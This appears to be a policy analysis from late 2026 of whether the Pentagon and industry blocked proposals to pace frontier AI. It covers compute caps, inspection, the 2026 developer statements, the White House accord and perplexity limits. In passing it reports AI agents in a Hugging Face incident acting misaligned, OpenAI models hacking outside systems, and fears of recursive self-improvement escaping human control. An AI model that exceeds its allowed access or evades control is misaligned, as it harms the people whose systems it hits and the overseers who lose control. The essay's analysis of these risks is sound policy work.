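The military's procedures for testing AI are also weak. A presidential memorandum of 5 June called for reliable and controllable models, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it did not make any office responsible for checking them or fund the work. They add that the Pentagon has cleared more suppliers without a matching increase in its ability to evaluate their products. Wilkins recounts that the military nearly sent a team to seize a Chinese cargo ship after a chatbot invented a manifest listing nuclear weapons.

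Secret work can be careful. The weapons laboratories discovered the danger in their own artillery shell in 1988, and the government disabled the shells. A military programme would also have less reason to rush a product to market and might guard its models better against theft. These advantages would matter less if commanders believed they were racing China, because they would then have another reason to hurry.

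An exemption that won the Pentagon's consent would also make an agreement with China harder to reach. The Soviet official Ken Alibek suspected the Americans of secretly continuing their biological weapons programme, and Chinese officials would have better grounds for suspicion if American law openly allowed the Pentagon to train models that nobody else could. China would then be less likely to slow down, which would strengthen the American argument for racing.

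### Limits on the exempt work

Some supporters of a pause answer that a pause with a military exemption has failed, so the objection counts against the exemption and not against pausing. That is correct, but without the exemption they don't have the Pentagon's consent.

A compromise would exempt the military from the civilian rules while limiting the total computing power available to its programmes. If a frontier model takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train and one advanced chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a military programme with 1,000 chips would need almost 80 years to train the model. A programme with 100,000 chips would need less than ten months. The number of chips therefore limits how fast an exempt programme can train such a model, although better algorithms would shorten these times.

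The chips that run finished models can also train new ones. The Pentagon would ask for enough chips to serve more than a million users, and that many might be enough to train a frontier model if officials diverted them. A ceiling on chips would therefore need inspectors who could check how the military was using its chips.

Inspectors with security clearances could visit exempt data centres and report to Congress in secret. They could confirm the size of a training run without reading the military's data, much as an electricity meter records how much power a factory uses but not what it makes. They would need to be independent of the Pentagon and have the legal power to stop a run. The military would worry about leaks, as it did when a mock chemical inspection revealed classified information about rocket fuel. Inspection by cleared Americans might also fail to reassure China, which would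 want its own inspectors.

Congress could avoid much of this by exempting only the military's use of existing models. Commanders could then use those models for any lawful purpose, and no secret programme could train a larger one. But the Pentagon would still lose the next generation of models, as it would under a cap with no exemption, so it would have little reason to drop its opposition.

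## The 2026 call to slow frontier AI

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI developers publicly asked for a slowdown, and the president and the Pentagon refused. This is the most direct test of the pessimistic claim so far, although the developers made their request in an essay rather than through a bill. No one knows whether a military exemption would win the Pentagon's consent to a cap on AI training, because no such cap has come close to passing.

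### The pause proposed in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it. The Pentagon's chief information officer rejected the idea, and so did defence-industry witnesses at a Senate Armed Services subcommittee hearing that April, including Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar. The main worry was that China would use the time to catch up.

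Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, but for a different reason. The models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so researchers would have learned little from the extra months. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

No leading developer paused, and no government forced one to. The Pentagon's objection probably made no difference, because the companies that would have had to pause did not want to.

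### What the developers asked for in 2026

As late as June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for testing models, not for slowing AI development. Independent evaluators would check every model above some level of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. Amodei added that stricter measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon".

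The first organised request came from employees of the leading developers, who published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July, about a week after the break-in at Hugging Face became public. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The signatories wrote that the world lacked the tools to "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them. They were particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

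The signatories wanted the means to slow down later, with a neutral party to check that every company did so. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

Amodei went further on 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next models. The Hugging Face incident had also persuaded him that a more capable group of agents, if equally misaligned, could do catastrophic damage. Amodei proposed three steps:

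1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives outside experts the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
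3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify it.

He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. He was asking for less than the signatories of the 2023 letter, who wanted training above a certain level to stop.

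The steps also depended on different parties. A company can take the first step, admitting evaluators, on its own. Agreeing with competitors to slow down carries antitrust risk, so the second step needed the US government's help, and the third needed China's.

### Support and its limits

According to Stanciuc, Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Musk agreed too, and Népszava reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, did as well. These four men ran most of the companies that build American frontier models.

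The Associated Press reported that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. That week, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that a slowdown was easier to endorse than to carry out.

OpenAI's conduct over the following weeks was mixed. On 29 September it launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

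### Who refused, and why

Trump responded on 13 September, telling reporters at his resort in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it there. He allowed that "we can put guardrails", but said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", Stanciuc reports. He was therefore arguing both that the race mattered and that the danger was imaginary. In the game described earlier, a leader who thinks the danger is small should race whatever China does, so a Chinese promise to slow down would not change his mind.

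Pentagon officials argued that a slower pace would give America's adversaries a chance to gain ground, according to Népszava, which reported Air Force Secretary Troy Meink's remarks on 17 September. A week later Graham reported the AI chief's phrase about "unilateral disarmament". The phrase fits the second of Amodei's steps, which would bind American companies before China had agreed to anything. But it doesn't fit the third step, or Amodei's wish to keep the export controls that hold China back.

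Meta was the exception among the large developers. Its head, Mark Zuckerberg, said no to slowing down, according to a headline in Népszava, although his chief scientist had signed the July statement.

David Sacks, the technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, was already arguing with Amodei in August. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Amodei replied that people in Silicon Valley tend to think all regulation slows technology and ends up serving the largest companies, while people elsewhere see it as a check on corporate power. He said which view is right depends on the rule. Both this exchange and Emil Michael's remark about a "doom loop" came before the September proposal, so neither was a reply to it.

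Members of Congress responded to the call in different ways. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence in Washington" and that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but unlikely to do so quickly. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries asked for a law without delay. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said an AI system that escaped control could harm the Pentagon as easily as any other organisation, and criticised the department for having so far avoided its responsibility to assess such risks.

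### The voluntary accord

The White House offered the companies a milder agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Basu writes that the text mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

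Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. Zuckerberg had refused a slowdown, but his company could sign the accord, presumably because it didn't require anyone to slow down. It included the scrutiny Amodei had proposed but not the restraint.

Trump also turned down the third step, for now. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he refused despite progress at a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping. But the White House did set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei later praised. The hotline may help the two countries contain an accident, but it does not commit either to slowing down.

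### Demands for stronger limits

Some politicians wanted much more than Amodei did. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, had long argued for slower development because he feared mass job losses. After the November elections he declared AI a national emergency and called for Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). News From The States' *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reported that a group of current and incoming House Democrats called on 17 November for a national moratorium on new AI data centres. Developers could still train models in existing data centres, but a moratorium would limit how fast their computing power could grow, and it would also affect the Pentagon's suppliers.

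The public seems to want rules for AI but not to trust the people asking for them. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91 percent of Americans said the country should set up safety guardrails for AI, and 74 percent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. If the same people answered both questions, at least 65 percent hold both views. But "guardrails" could mean many things, and someone who wants chatbots to be safe for children may have no opinion about the pace of AI training.

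### The proposals of November and December

On 30 November both leading developers published more detailed ideas. In his second essay, Amodei outlined a law with five elements. Three are forms of scrutiny (risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators), and two would restrain development (a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a broader commitment to pacing). He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely.

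He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he backed three bills to tighten controls on chips in response to the worry about China. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, supports these measures but doubts Anthropic's strategy of staying in the lead to set an example. He thinks the company pushes its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that even its own safety standards are "woefully inadequate".

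In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) overstates the essay's "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, since OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

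A limit like this needs a measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. It shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the word that actually came at position *i*, and the passage has *N* words, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub> )

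A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. If its successor raised that probability to one in eight, perplexity would fall to 8. Developers could agree, for example, that nobody would go below 8 on a chosen set of texts until they had shown that their safeguards worked.

On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought the limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training rewards its successes. This training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit while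 building a more dangerous model.

By early December, the two companies agreed that there should be a limit and were arguing about how to measure it. The Pentagon's opposition had not deterred them from discussing it.

### Did the Pentagon or its contractors decide the outcome?

The order of events gives the pessimistic claim little help.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August | Sacks | Attacked Amodei's views on regulation |
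| 10 September | Michael and Trump | Separately dismissed fears about AI |
| 12 September | Amodei, Altman and Musk | Called for a slowdown |
| 13 September | Trump | Rejected it |
| By 17 September | Meink | Called AI a race the country cannot lose |
| By 24 September | The Pentagon's AI chief | Warned against "unilateral disarmament" |
| 29 September | The White House and six companies | Agreed on voluntary controls |

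Trump rejected the proposal about a day after it appeared, before the best-known Pentagon objections. That was too little time for anyone to organise much of a campaign against it, though enough for a phone call. Trump probably already knew the Pentagon's view, because its officials had been making the same objections since 2023.

The later statements are also weak evidence of what the military would have done on its own. Meink and the AI chief work for Trump, and officials seldom publicly endorse what the president has just rejected. The Pentagon had already taken the same view under Biden, so its opposition was probably sincere. That does not mean it caused Trump's opposition.

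The evidence that the technology industry influenced Trump is better. In May, he put off signing an order on testing models after a phone call from Sacks. No comparable account has emerged of a general or a weapons maker changing Trump's mind about a limit on AI. Basu writes that Trump increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, which would be reason enough for him to refuse. When Trump wanted a public agreement on safety, he invited AI developers and a chipmaker to sign it. Several of them sell to the Pentagon, but none is a traditional defence contractor.

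Nobody blocked the proposal's step on evaluators. Anthropic has begun working with them, and the accord recommends something similar for the other signatories. Limits on the pace of development needed the administration's help, which Trump had already refused, and he also turned down cooperation with China. He could have given the same answers for the same reasons even if every Pentagon official had kept quiet, and Congress would still have been in no hurry to overrule him.

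The Pentagon could have made more difference by supporting the proposal. In 1997 the endorsement of military leaders made it easier for Republican senators to vote for the chemical weapons treaty. A defence secretary who told Trump that uncontrolled AI threatened American forces might have been harder to dismiss than Amodei, whom the Pentagon was fighting in court. By refusing, the Pentagon may have deprived the proposal of its most persuasive possible ally, but that is much less than blocking a limit that would otherwise have passed.

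The Pentagon may still be able to stop a limit, since it had no need to try while the president agreed with it. A harder test would come if a president wanted a slowdown and the military opposed it, as the two disagreed over landmines under Clinton.

### Other explanations

**Commercial rivalry** explains some of the resistance. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Meta may have refused because it did not want to protect Anthropic's lead, but OpenAI and xAI had the same reason and did not refuse. They may have expected nothing to come of the proposal, or the summer's incidents may have alarmed them. Rivalry explains the president's decision only if one of the rivals persuaded him.

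Distrust of the companies hurt the call for a slowdown more than their rivals' opposition did, because it divided people who wanted AI under control. Karpf favours regulation but objects to letting the industry police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a different way to arrange safety talks. The administration similarly called the request "moat-digging". Distrust is a reasonable objection to a slowdown that the companies run themselves, but a poor one to a law with independent inspectors, which Amodei was asking for by November.

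Trump and the Pentagon shared one reason, fear of China. If that had been their only reason, they would probably have been interested in a limit that China also accepted and that inspectors could check. Instead, Trump rejected calls to work with China on safety shortly after meeting Xi. He may have thought such a deal impossible to verify, but his remarks fit better with a wish to stay ahead and a belief that the dangers were not real.

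**Inaction in Congress** would probably have been enough to stop any new law in 2026. The proposal appeared less than eight weeks before the elections, and earlier limits had taken much longer to win support. Supporters of a halt to nuclear tests, for example, won votes in the House for years before they won one in the Senate. The Congress that meets in January may be more willing to act, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that its bills would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so supporters would need many Republicans.

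President Trump's own preference is the best single explanation for what happened in September, and the slowness of Congress explains why nobody overruled him. The Pentagon and some commercial interests agreed with him, but there is little evidence that either decided the matter.

### What the record may be hiding

That conclusion depends on public evidence, and private lobbying leaves little of it. Companies do not have to disclose in their lobbying reports which side they took, and the reports for October to December are not due until 20 January 2027. Federal law does not count an executive who phones the president once as a lobbyist, and it does not cover Pentagon officials who advise the president. The public learned of Sacks's call in May only because people talked to reporters.

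Better evidence may come from the president's own files, but not for years. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can normally start requesting a president's papers five years after he leaves office, and he can keep confidential advice closed for up to twelve. If Trump serves out his term, that means waiting until at least 2034, and perhaps until 2041 for confidential advice. Historians changed their account of Safeguard after learning from the archives that Bell Laboratories had privately doubted the system it was building. A memo from a contractor or a general, dated shortly before 13 September 2026, could change the account of Trump's refusal just as much.
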